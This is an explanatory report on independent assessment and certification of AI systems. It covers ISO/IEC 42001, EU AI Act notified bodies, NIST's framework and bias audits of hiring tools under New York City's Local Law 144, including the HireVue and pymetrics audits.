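ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, specifies requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to control its AI work. The organisation must assess risks, consider how its systems affect people and society, train its staff, audit itself and correct what it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation must justify leaving any out. The standard sets no minimum accuracy for any AI system.

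Certification companies, not ISO, issue certificates for ISO/IEC 42001. The rules for these companies are mainly in ISO/IEC 17021-1, which applies to management systems of every kind. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds rules for AI, including what auditors need to know and how to calculate audit time. A certification company must follow these rules to be accredited, but accreditation is voluntary, so a buyer should check whether a certificate comes from an accredited company.

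Certification starts with a two-stage audit. In stage 1, the auditors read the organisation's documents, agree on the scope and decide whether the organisation is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they interview staff and sample records to see whether people follow the procedures and whether the procedures work. Someone outside the audit team then decides whether to grant the certificate, which lasts three years. The auditors return for a smaller surveillance audit at least once in each calendar year, the first within 12 months of the decision. They carry out a fuller audit before the certificate is renewed.

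Suppose the triage vendor applies. In stage 2, the auditors pick five of the 40 changes the vendor made to its software last year. One of them, a new urgency threshold, lacks the approval that the vendor's own procedure requires. The vendor has to find out why and prevent a repeat. This finding is valuable because an unapproved threshold could harm patients. But the auditors don't run the tool on patients' records, so they might accept a dangerous threshold that the right manager had approved.

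Jacobs and colleagues similarly argue that accreditation under ISO/IEC 17021-1 alone does not show that a certifier can assess a technical system. When European accreditors recommend that standard for notified bodies, they therefore add requirements on product knowledge. For the procedure in Annex VII, they prefer ISO/IEC 17065, a standard for bodies that certify products. A hospital can learn something about a vendor's practices from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but very little about the vendor's tool.

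ISO/IEC 17021-1 has more precise rules on consultancy than Article 31. Neither a certification company nor any other part of the same legal entity may offer consultancy on management systems. Individuals who have advised a client should take no part in its certification for at least two years. The same period applies if a related company gave the advice, or if the certifier carried out the client's internal audits. Certifiers may not suggest that certification will be easier or cheaper with a particular consultant.

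Two years is a reasonable compromise. Many of the adviser's procedures can change in that time, though friendships will probably last longer. A permanent ban would be safer, but it would exclude many of the people who understand AI management best, and there are still few of them.

### The client chooses and pays

Jacobs and colleagues report that scholars have criticised the AI Act for giving its outside checks to private companies under contract to the providers they assess. A provider of a biometric system can generally choose any designated notified body in the EU, and the client of an ISO/IEC 42001 audit can choose any certifier in the world. Both normally pay the assessor and are free to pick a lenient one. ISO/IEC 17021-1 recognises income from clients as a potential threat to impartiality.

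The usual reply is that the assessors are themselves supervised. Each member state has a single accreditation body, a non-profit public authority that does not compete for customers. A state must also designate each notified body, and can suspend or withdraw that designation. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 37 Challenge to the Competence of Notified Bodies* explains that the Commission must investigate when there is reason to doubt that a body is competent or still meets Article 31. The Act also allows fines for notified bodies that break its independence rules.

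This supervision can change a notified body's incentives. Suppose a body has 50 clients paying equal fees, and one threatens to leave unless it gets a certificate it doesn't deserve. Giving in keeps one fee, but the body would lose all 50 if the authorities found out and withdrew its designation. Refusing is therefore more profitable if the chance of discovery is above 2%. The threshold is higher if the body is lenient with everyone and gains ten extra clients as a result. It then gains 10 fees but risks 60, so honesty is more profitable only if the chance of discovery is above 10 in 60, or about 17%.

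The reply therefore depends on how often supervisors notice leniency. They can easily check whether a body owns shares in a client or sells consultancy, but it is much harder to tell from a file that an examiner asked too few questions. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 32 Presumption of Conformity with Requirements Relating to Notified Bodies* sets out a presumption that a body meeting the relevant harmonised standards also meets Article 31, as far as the standards cover it. This saves duplicate work, but it could make leniency harder to detect and encourage authorities to rely on one another's paperwork.

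A medical device case shows that an accredited and supervised assessor can follow its procedures for ten years and miss a fraud. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone while TÜV Rheinland, a notified body, was checking its quality system. TÜV Rheinland visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and did not inspect the implants or the business records. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that the law had required such inspections only if there was evidence of a problem. The case doesn't show that the fee made TÜV Rheinland lenient, because the manufacturer had deceived it. Medical device law now requires unannounced audits.

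The AI Act contains two ways to weaken the tie between assessor and client. First, if police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions are to use a biometric system that needs a notified body, a public supervisory authority assesses it, and the provider cannot choose its assessor. Second, a newer provision makes the Commission's AI Office responsible for the outside assessment of certain high-risk systems, chiefly those built on a general-purpose model from the same company and those in very large online platforms. The Commission entrusts this work to a notified body acting on its behalf and can withdraw the task at once if the body performs badly.

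The provider still pays the notified body directly, according to the text on EUR-Lex, but no longer hires it. The notified body therefore has less reason to please the provider and more reason to please the Commission. The arrangement covers few systems. It resembles part of what researchers tried with factory auditors in Gujarat, although they also changed where the auditors' fees came from.

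## What the frameworks cover besides fairness, and what they leave out

An assessor independent of the vendor can still miss a serious fault if the framework doesn't cover it. The frameworks described so far come from Europe or international standards bodies, and the main American one should be considered alongside them.

### NIST's four functions

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency. It is voluntary. arc42's *NIST AI RMF*, a short online guide, notes that it defines a process for managing risk, not a fixed set of controls. The process has four functions, which a hospital could apply to its triage tool:

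- Govern: the hospital decides who answers for the tool, who may change its thresholds and who can switch it off.
- Map: it works out how nurses will use the tool and whom a mistake would hurt.
- Measure: it tests for those risks and keeps track of the results.
- Manage: it decides which risks to tackle first, and which to accept.

The functions in NIST's framework have 72 subcategories, according to *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, an anonymous online summary. But Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* that the guidance on specific evaluation techniques was "fairly broad". One practitioner they interviewed still thought it was useful to build a framework like NIST's into a tool, because many companies don't know where to start.

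The framework may soon cover fewer topics. In July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST was still working on the revision in August 2026. Whoever writes the list of topics also influences what assessors find, though discussions of independence usually concern the assessor.

### Ten subjects in six frameworks

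In the table below, "yes" means that a framework covers a subject by name, "partly" means that it covers the subject only indirectly or in general terms, and "no" means that it sets no requirement on the subject.

| Subject | ALTAI | Z-Inspection | Fraunhofer catalogue | AI Act (high-risk) | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Robustness | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
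| Security | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Privacy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Transparency | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human oversight | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Accountability | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Environment | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Social benefit | Partly | Yes | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Redress | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |

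ISO/IEC 42001 often gets a "partly" rating because the organisation's own risk assessment determines how much attention a subject receives. The AI Act gets the same rating for privacy because it leaves most of that subject to data protection law.

The table makes the broad frameworks look stronger than they are, because it counts a single question in ALTAI as much as a legal duty backed by a fine. Frameworks that require more proof generally cover fewer subjects. ALTAI and Z-Inspection cover almost every subject, but ALTAI relies on a company's own answers and Z-Inspection has no power to enforce its advice. The Fraunhofer catalogue calls for measurable criteria where possible, but has no dimension for the environment, social benefit or redress. A buyer who wants both breadth and proof would have to combine several frameworks.

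The frameworks also differ in what they offer at each stage of a system's life.

| Framework | Design | Development | Deployment | Monitoring | Decommissioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTAI | Questions for discussion | The same questions | The same questions | A question about when to repeat the review | Little |
| Z-Inspection | Advice on what to build | Suggested tests | Can be part of a buyer's acceptance test | Repeat checks, if the team recommends them | Logs that help in designing a replacement |
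| Fraunhofer catalogue | Risk analysis and targets | Documented measures and tests | Overall verdict | A plan, judged in advance | Little |
| AI Act (high-risk) | Risk management | Data checks, tests and documentation | Assessment before sale | Data collection, incident reports, recalls | Documentation kept for ten years |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Company procedures | Company procedures | Company procedures | Company procedures and yearly audits | Little |
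| NIST | Guidance | Guidance | Guidance | Guidance | Guidance |

Monitoring is weaker in practice than it looks in this table. RAi UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from a British research network, reports that many organisations deploy systems without clear plans for continuous evaluation. NIST's guidance covers the whole lifecycle but is voluntary. The AI Act will require monitoring of high-risk systems, though providers will do most of it themselves.

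### Ten instruments, scored

In July 2026, the Digital Trust Council published a broader comparison by Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), *Closing the AI Trust Gap*. They picked ten instruments of different kinds, including the AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, a safety benchmark for language models, Microsoft's toolbox for developers and two certification schemes. Working from public documents, they rated each instrument as strong, partial or none on dimensions they had fixed in advance. The text mentions eight dimensions, but the published table has seven. Counting the ratings in that table gives the following picture:

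| Dimension | Strong | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Measurement | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Assurance | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Lifecycle | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Legitimacy (a voice for affected people) | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Market signal (a result buyers can use) | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Impact (evidence of good outcomes) | 0 | 8 | 2 |

Papakonstantinou and colleagues conclude that the AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework together give a good basis for checking an organisation's processes and controls. But none of the ten instruments requires evidence that a system benefits anyone. For example, the Copenhagen cardiac arrest detector's alerts did not significantly improve dispatchers' recognition of cardiac arrests, yet a system like it could satisfy all three frameworks.

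Affected people also have little say. Only UNESCO's instrument got a strong rating for legitimacy, because its method includes public participation. Even there, the participants' views do not become measures of success. RAi UK similarly found that developers rarely design systems with the people who will use them.

The Digital Trust Council argues for independent certification, so the comparison supports a conclusion its publisher already favours. Including "market signal" as a dimension favours certification, because certification is meant to give buyers a recognisable signal. The only strong rating on that dimension went to a certification scheme, the Swiss Digital Trust Label. The reasons for individual scores are in a separate annex, and the main paper doesn't report how often different scorers agreed. The finding on benefit is more reliable, because readers can check whether an instrument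 asks for evidence of benefit.

It is harder to settle whether frameworks should demand evidence of benefit. The demand seems reasonable for a triage tool, and the owners of the Copenhagen system managed to run a randomised trial, but a general-purpose chatbot has no single benefit to test. Papakonstantinou and colleagues answer doubts about feasibility by arguing that leading companies already hold test results, monitoring logs and incident records, which a certifier would only need to standardise and verify. However, most of those records concern harm, and they acknowledge that nobody has mature, widely adopted measures of benefit. They propose several tiers of certificate, with the lowest relying on evidence that many companies already have. That is practical, but the lowest tier would then provide little evidence of benefit, which is the gap they set out to close.

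They also want certifiers to have no conflict of interest with the AI industry. They recognise that industry could capture the certifiers too, and ask for public-interest governance and regular checks on whether different certifiers reach consistent results.

### Which subjects have measures

Some gaps in the frameworks exist because there are few measures to draw on. In *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, McCormack and Bendechache reviewed 63 publications and sorted the criteria they found by the EU's seven requirements. They found a number of technical measures for fairness and technical robustness, a handful for privacy and transparency, and none for human oversight, accountability, or societal and environmental well-being.

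*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collects 791 individual measures from 257 computing papers and sorts them under 11 ethical principles, with a few under more than one.

| Principle | Measures |
|---|---|
| Fairness | 367 |
| Transparency | 167 |
| Privacy | 112 |
| Trust | 84 |
| Freedom and autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence, solidarity, dignity, sustainability and responsibility, combined | 79 |

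The two reviews don't fully agree. "None" is too strong for the environment, because Rismani and colleagues found at least 15 measures of sustainability, such as the energy a system consumes. They also found measures of how often users follow an AI system's suggestions, which an assessor could use to check whether nurses oversee a triage tool or just click "accept". Their count understates work on robustness, which is not one of the 11 principles. They acknowledge that their search could miss measures that researchers did not present as ethical ones. The search also ended in August 2023, so it misses most work on recent language models. They have since released the collection, described in Rismani, Davis and colleagues (2025), *Responsible AI measures dataset for ethics evaluation of AI systems*, so assessors can look up the measures for a given principle.

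Nearly all of the 84 measures of trust concern how users interact with a system's output, and they include users' own ratings of how much they trust the system. A high rating could mean that the system deserves trust, or only that it sounds convincing.

Many of the other measures are also hard to use in an assessment. Only 213 of the 791 had an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, and few of the papers that gave one discussed where to set the threshold. More than half of the measures apply to the model and over two fifths to its output, but very few cover the whole system. Rismani and colleagues found no case in which researchers had linked a measurement of one component to harm that users later experienced. In the triage example, an assessor can calculate how faithful the tool's explanations are without knowing whether unfaithful ones have ever led a nurse to send a sick patient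 home.

The frameworks are not solely to blame for this, because a catalogue cannot include tests that nobody has invented. But assessors may come to mistake the subjects they can measure for the important ones, and a report with twelve fairness figures and one sentence on redress may look thorough.

### What auditors' tools can and cannot do

Ojewale and colleagues looked at the tools that auditors work with, from checklists to software. They interviewed 35 practitioners at 24 organisations and classified 390 tools, a number that had risen to 435 in the later version that Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite. In the 2024 version, nearly half of the tools help auditors to set standards, and about 120 help them to analyse a system's performance. About 45 help to discover harms, 13 or 14 support campaigns for change, and just two help to communicate the results. (The paper's text and table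 give slightly different counts.)

The practitioners noticed the emphasis on fairness. One wanted guidance on "the non-fairness components of an audit". Another described having to assemble open-source tools to cover criteria such as explainability, privacy and transparency, which takes expertise that many auditors lack. *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, a 2025 workshop abstract that appears to draw on the same research, adds that evaluation methods often cover only one language. A single-language method would miss the main fairness problem in Copenhagen, where the detector did worse with callers who spoke no Danish.

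Poor access to data was among the most frequent complaints. One auditor at a civil society organisation said that companies usually let in only "the people who are willing to say nice things" about the technology. If that is common, assessors face a conflict of interest that rules on fees would not catch, because even an assessor paid by a charity would have a reason to hold back criticism to keep access. Some journalists saw advantages in gathering data from outside the company. One argued that the view from inside is very limited and that outside analysis can often reveal more, though the software for collecting such data tends to break. Ojewale and colleagues found their interviewees largely through professional contacts in North America and Europe, so the complaints may not be typical of auditors elsewhere.

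### A prototype for third-party assurance

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, tried to build a framework without these gaps. They set five requirements for it:

1. It examines both how an organisation built a system and what came of it.
2. It covers every stage from the first idea to monitoring, and everyone involved, including the people the system affects.
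3. It gives assessors clear instructions.
4. It produces concrete recommendations.
5. It has evidence that it is usable and effective.

Their prototype has four parts. A table sets out who is responsible for what at each stage, an interview guide lists questions for each role, and a "maturity matrix" describes four levels of practice for each topic, from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The fourth part is a report template, where the assessor enters separate grades for the process and the outcome. The system as a whole gets one of four grades: too little access to judge, below the baseline, at the baseline, or in line with best practice. The first grade is a good idea because it lets an assessor report a company's secrecy instead of guessing.

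Kim and colleagues define a third party as anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. This requires less independence than the term suggests, because a colleague from another department could qualify. ISO/IEC would classify an assessment by that colleague as self-assessment.

Two members of the research team tested the prototype on two real systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm, which had already abandoned it. The other was a tool for allocating housing assistance at a public agency, which was still testing it. The researchers interviewed four people about the first system and seven about the second. They learned that the firm had built the tagging tool partly because managers wanted to be seen doing something with AI, and that it had not properly consulted the intended users. One designer described the result as "building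 something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, a staff member wanted to know how the tool affected people but had no way to find out.

A test of accuracy would have missed these useful findings. Yet the trial omitted much of what the framework is meant to cover. The researchers collected no data on outcomes, such as the model's performance, so they tested only half of the first requirement. They also interviewed nobody who needed housing. One of the agency's staff doubted that such people would understand the questions.

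Six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance then gave their opinions after a ten-minute presentation. Most thought the framework was comprehensive and would be usable, but one found it too general and another thought it was less suited to general-purpose AI. A third expert could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to third-party assurance.

Kim and colleagues rightly call their evidence exploratory. The people who ran the pilots were judging their own framework, which accountants would call a self-review threat. The project's funders include PwC, which sells assurance services and would gain from a larger market for them. Neither fact makes the findings wrong, but a trial by outsiders would be more convincing.

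### Would two assessors reach the same verdict?

If two honest assessors apply the same framework to the same system and disagree, the verdict depends on who assessed it. Kim and colleagues do not report testing whether assessors using their framework agree. Two researchers separately analysed three of the interview transcripts and largely agreed on the themes, but this does not show that assessors would agree on a grade. Three of the six experts warned that assessors' skills or judgement could lead to errors.

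The wording of the maturity matrix suggests they were right. In the part on whether a system fits an organisation's work, one difference between a "basic" and an "intermediate" process is that the first has "room for improvement" and the second has "some room for improvement". For outcomes, a "basic" system must fit "some" existing best practices and an "intermediate" one must fit "most" of them. This boundary matters because "basic" is the baseline and "intermediate" already counts as best practice.

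Other frameworks also raise doubts. The Z-Inspection teams in Copenhagen and Brescia filed nearly the same concern under different requirements. Users of ALTAI's web tool disagreed about whether a high score was good. The Fraunhofer catalogue should do better on measurements such as sensitivity, but its final verdict still depends on which risks the assessor finds acceptable.

Measuring agreement would not be difficult. Suppose two assessors each examine the same 100 systems, and each passes 80. Both pass 72 of them and both fail 12, so they agree on 84. That sounds high, but they would agree on 68 by chance, because 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A common statistic, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

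Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no more than chance, so these assessors are halfway between.

Vendors can also exploit the disagreement. The two assessors split on 16 systems. If every vendor could guess which assessor would be more lenient on its system and hired that one, 88 systems would pass instead of 80, and failures would drop from 20 to 12. Clearer criteria would reduce this effect, as would not letting vendors choose their assessor.

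## Hiring tools: paid audits and New York City's Local Law 144

Companies that sell automated hiring tools were among the first AI vendors to pay outsiders for an audit and publish the result. In 2021 New York City passed a law that requires a yearly audit of some of these tools and defines who counts as an independent auditor.

### HireVue: an audit of one use case

HireVue sells software that assesses job applicants through recorded video interviews and games. In 2020 it hired ORCAA, a consultancy led by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, to examine one use of its standard assessments. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) explains that the software scored early-career applicants on eight qualities, such as adaptability and communication, and then ranked them. The highest-ranked applicants went on to an interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a person reviewed the rest.

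ORCAA describes its audit of HireVue as "an extended conversation". It interviewed HireVue's staff, a client, a fairness researcher and organisations that represent minority and neuro-atypical candidates, then worked with HireVue on a list of concerns and remedies. ORCAA did not examine the software's code or training data, according to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), although HireVue said it had not limited the auditors' access.

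ORCAA's main finding was that HireVue's assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". That seems premature, because HireVue was still studying whether an applicant's accent affected the scores. ORCAA also accepted HireVue's word that it had carried out the agreed remedies.

The interviews did lead to some useful discoveries. HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for a person to score, mainly because they contained too little speech. The rate differed between ethnic groups, and HireVue traced much of the gap to very short answers such as "I don't know", which minority candidates gave more often. It closed the gap by having the algorithm score short answers too. Applicants are now treated more uniformly, but ORCAA's report doesn't show whether the algorithm gives those answers higher or lower scores than a person would.

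HireVue paid ORCAA for the audit. In its report, ORCAA gives neither the fee nor any safeguards for its independence, and it praises HireVue for choosing to be audited. HireVue (2021) announced in its press release that it would continue to work with ORCAA, which creates a self-interest threat. These facts don't prove that ORCAA was lenient, but readers have little assurance that it wasn't.

The public dispute was about HireVue's press release, which quoted the main finding and called the audited assessment "a representative use case". ORCAA had written that the use case was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business, and that this was "not a comprehensive audit". It had encouraged HireVue to pick a difficult case because more can be learned from difficult cases. HireVue replied that its press release had specified the scenario, that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single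 use case, and that this one overlapped substantially with the assessments most candidates take. Alex Engler, in Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, concluded that HireVue had misrepresented the audit. VentureBeat reported that readers had to sign a legal agreement before they could check the audit. O'Neil told The Markup that she could not comment.

### pymetrics: an audit of the source code

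pymetrics asks applicants to play short games and compares the way they play with the way a client's successful employees do. In summer 2020, computer scientists at Northeastern University audited its claim that its models satisfy the four-fifths rule. This rule of thumb from US federal guidelines treats a hiring process as suspect if one group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the rate for the most successful group.

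Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, describe how they tried to stay independent while taking the company's money. They considered working for free but worried that this would exclude auditors without other funding and exploit graduate students. Northeastern University's *University-Industry Sponsored Research Agreement* with pymetrics, which they published, contains most of the safeguards:

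- pymetrics paid $104,465 to the university, not to the auditors personally.
- It could not edit the results or stop their publication, except to protect trade secrets or to file a patent first.
- It got 30 days' notice before publication, and could use that time to start fixing any problems and have the fixes mentioned in the report.
- The lead auditor agreed not to work for a competitor.

The auditors also kept their planned tests secret from pymetrics. Their final report, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues' *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, says that all payments were "up-front". This is a slight exaggeration, since the contract made the last third payable up to 30 days after the project ended. The paper says only that pymetrics paid before the auditors delivered their findings. This matters more, because it meant pymetrics could not withhold payment over a bad result.

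The auditors had far more access than ORCAA used. They asked five questions and examined the source code, the records of seven models built for clients, and the full data for one of those models.

| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Does the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly? | Yes, for two sexes and five racial or ethnic groups |
| Do the models use race or sex as an input? | No |
| Can a client trick the system into releasing a biased model? | The auditors tried with manipulated data and failed |
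| Can a careless or malicious employee release one? | The software would allow it, but each model needs a checklist of over 100 questions and a second reviewer |
| Does the way pymetrics fills in missing data distort the test? | It affects groups differently, but not enough to change the result |

The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed, subject to a long list of exclusions. They had agreed in advance not to question the four-fifths rule or to test combined groups such as Black women. pymetrics had wanted to explore such groups, but feared legal trouble if it chose a less accurate model to meet a standard that regulators don't recognise. The auditors also did not check whether the games predict job performance, whether pymetrics protects personal data, or how its models treat applicants after launch.

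The presentation of this audit can also be criticized, because four of the published paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics. According to a footnote, they contributed to the paper's background, design and discussion but did not write or alter the audit's methods or results. The auditors wrote the separate final report alone, and published it with one section removed at pymetrics' request. This is much more open than HireVue's approach, but a paper that calls an audit independent would be more convincing if none of its authors worked for the audited company.

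### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. It covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to score, classify or recommend people for jobs or promotions, provided the output "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. The city's rules define this narrowly. The output must be the only factor in the decision, count for more than any other factor, or overrule conclusions reached in other ways. An employer can therefore decide, without anyone's approval, that its tool is exempt because recruiters give the score no more weight than a CV.

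An employer using a covered tool must have an independent auditor carry out a bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it on them. The fine is $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones. The law sets no minimum result, so an employer can publish very poor figures and keep using the tool, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply.

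Employers are responsible for the audit, but Bloomberg Government's *Workplace AI Vendors, Employers Rush to Set Bias Auditing Bar* reports that several employers may share one if it includes their data. Some vendors, including HireVue, have therefore commissioned audits for their clients.

The rules define an independent auditor as a person or group capable of "objective and impartial judgment" on everything within the scope of the audit. They exclude anyone who

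- has been involved in using, developing or distributing the tool,
- has an employment relationship with the employer or vendor at any point during the audit, or
- has a direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in the employer or vendor at any point during the audit.

The first exclusion has no time limit, which makes it stricter than the two-year gap for certifiers of management systems. The definition is otherwise lenient. The employer or vendor can choose and pay the auditor, and the city does not accredit auditors or limit how much of their income comes from one client. It is also unclear how much an auditor can advise a vendor before that counts as involvement in developing the tool. ORCAA helped HireVue plan changes to its assessments, and reasonable people could disagree about whether that would disqualify ORCAA from auditing those assessments under the law.

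Auditors also have a lot of freedom. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules let them decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit can leave out data from certain periods, as long as the summary discloses this.

### The impact ratio

The main result of a bias audit is the impact ratio, which auditors calculate in two steps:

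Selection rate = people in the group whom the tool selects ÷ all people in the group whom it assesses

Impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained records of about 4 million applications that pymetrics' models screened between December 2018 and December 2022. The rates below come from their paper, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. Selection here means that the model recommended the applicant.

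| Group | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 58.3 ÷ 58.3 = 1.00 |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 56.8 ÷ 58.3 = 0.97 |
| Asian | 53.3% | 53.3 ÷ 58.3 = 0.91 |
| Black | 52.5% | 52.5 ÷ 58.3 = 0.90 |

All four ratios are above 0.8, so the models appear to satisfy the four-fifths rule across all positions combined. However, federal guidelines apply the rule to each job separately. When Bommasani and colleagues did the same, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions with enough data, meaning that the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of positions tested. These positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. Only 40% of applicants had stated their race, so the exact figures could be wrong.

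An invented example with two jobs shows how combining data can hide a problem.

| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Job B | 250 of 500 (50%) | 150 of 500 (30%) | 0.60 |
| Both jobs | 850 of 1,500 (57%) | 750 of 1,500 (50%) | 0.88 |

The combined ratio looks acceptable because Job A has more applicants and treats both groups equally. Someone applying for Job B could not tell from it that Job B treats the groups unequally. Local Law 144 does not require a separate ratio for each job, so a vendor's audit of a whole platform can report only the combined ratio in the bottom row.

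The method for tools that give scores has a similar weakness. The auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and that 520 of the men and 480 of the women score above the median. The published summary would show an impact ratio for women of 48% ÷ 52% = 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers, and 70 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 3% ÷ 7% = 0.43.

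### What the bias audit leaves out

A bias audit under Local Law 144 has to cover sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. The combinations improve on the pymetrics audit, but the law requires no test for discrimination by age or disability, even though a timed game or a video interview can easily put a disabled applicant at a disadvantage. Although limited, ORCAA's conversations did cover this problem, and HireVue reworded interview questions that neuro-atypical candidates might misunderstand.

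The audit also does not test validity, meaning whether a tool's scores predict how well people do the job. A tool that picked applicants by lottery would have impact ratios close to 1 for every large group, even though it would be useless to the employer and unfair to good candidates. The audit does not cover how the employer protects applicants' data either. Candidates must be told which characteristics the tool assesses, but a rejected applicant has no right under this law to learn why the tool gave a low score. Overall, the audit tests part of one of the EU experts' seven requirements.

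Auditors may do more than the law requires. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023), an audit of pymetrics for Local Law 144, includes sections on governance and risk assessment. They take up about a page each, compared with eight pages on impact ratios.

Vendors can also make a narrow result sound broad, as HireVue did. Local Law 144 sets no standard of fairness, but Harver, which now owns pymetrics, said publicly that a later audit by BABL AI had found its assessments met "the required standards for fairness" and that its tools were "fair and unbiased".

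### Few published audits, and little enforcement

In the best-known study of compliance, *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have decided that theirs are exempt. The researchers call this null compliance, because an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that ignores the law. The published audits are also a poor guide to hiring tools in general. An employer that dislikes its results has a reason to decide that its tool is exempt, so the published results are probably more favourable than average.

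Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 people with experience of the new system, including auditors. They concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. Industry lobbying had helped narrow the definition of a covered tool until most companies could consider themselves exempt. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors, and disagreed widely about who was a legitimate auditor. The researchers identified four kinds of auditor, offering different services. Sixteen interviews can't show how common each problem is, but the account of exemptions fits the small number of published audits.

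A December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement of the law by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors found 17 potential violations among the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

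The department relied mostly on complaints and received only two about these tools in two years. Applicants who don't know an employer is using such a tool are unlikely to complain about it. Those who tried to complain might not have reached the department, because when the Comptroller's auditors made test calls to the city's hotline, operators misdirected three quarters of them.

The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November warning to its clients, reports that the department has a bigger budget, more staff, a new data analysis division and a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement. The commissioner's early priorities include algorithmic decision-making. WilmerHale advises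 companies to list their automated hiring tools, though law firms benefit when clients worry about enforcement.

Stricter enforcement should produce more audits, but broadening them would take a change in the law. A student was still calling for that change in November 2026, in *Telling Claude to 'max-out' your resume won't improve your recruiting chances*. Illinois has taken a different approach. Since January 2026, it has banned the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use AI for those decisions (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

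### Narrow rules or dependent auditors?

These results may be weak because the audits cover so little and employers can decide that they don't need one, or because auditors depend on the companies they audit.

Engler argues for the second explanation. Each team took money from the vendor it audited, but he points out that academics with other sources of income did the more thorough of the two early audits, and a firm that depends on client fees did the weaker one. This is suggestive, but it compares only two audits, which also differed in methods and scope.

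Other auditors have described pressure from clients. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded an auditing company, told The Markup that she had turned down work because companies demanded to review the audit before its release. O'Neil said she often lost work because lawyers feared an audit would find a problem that their company couldn't fix but could no longer claim not to know about. Work that careful auditors lose for these reasons may go to less careful ones.

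Still, most of the evidence from New York suggests that the rules are at fault. The students found no published audit for 373 of the 391 employers, and a lenient auditor cannot explain a missing audit. The city's own inspectors earned no fees from the 32 companies they checked, yet they overlooked most of the potential violations.

Wilson and colleagues audited pymetrics with strong safeguards for their independence, examined its code and tried hard to break the system. Bommasani and colleagues later found adverse impact in many of the positions it screened. Both findings can be true because the teams examined different things. Wilson's team checked the tests that pymetrics ran before launch, which used data from people who had already played its games. They warned that these people might not resemble the applicants for a particular job, and relied on pymetrics to recheck its models after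 launch, a process they did not audit. Bommasani's team examined outcomes for real applicants in each position. More independence would not have helped Wilson's team find a problem outside the scope of their audit.

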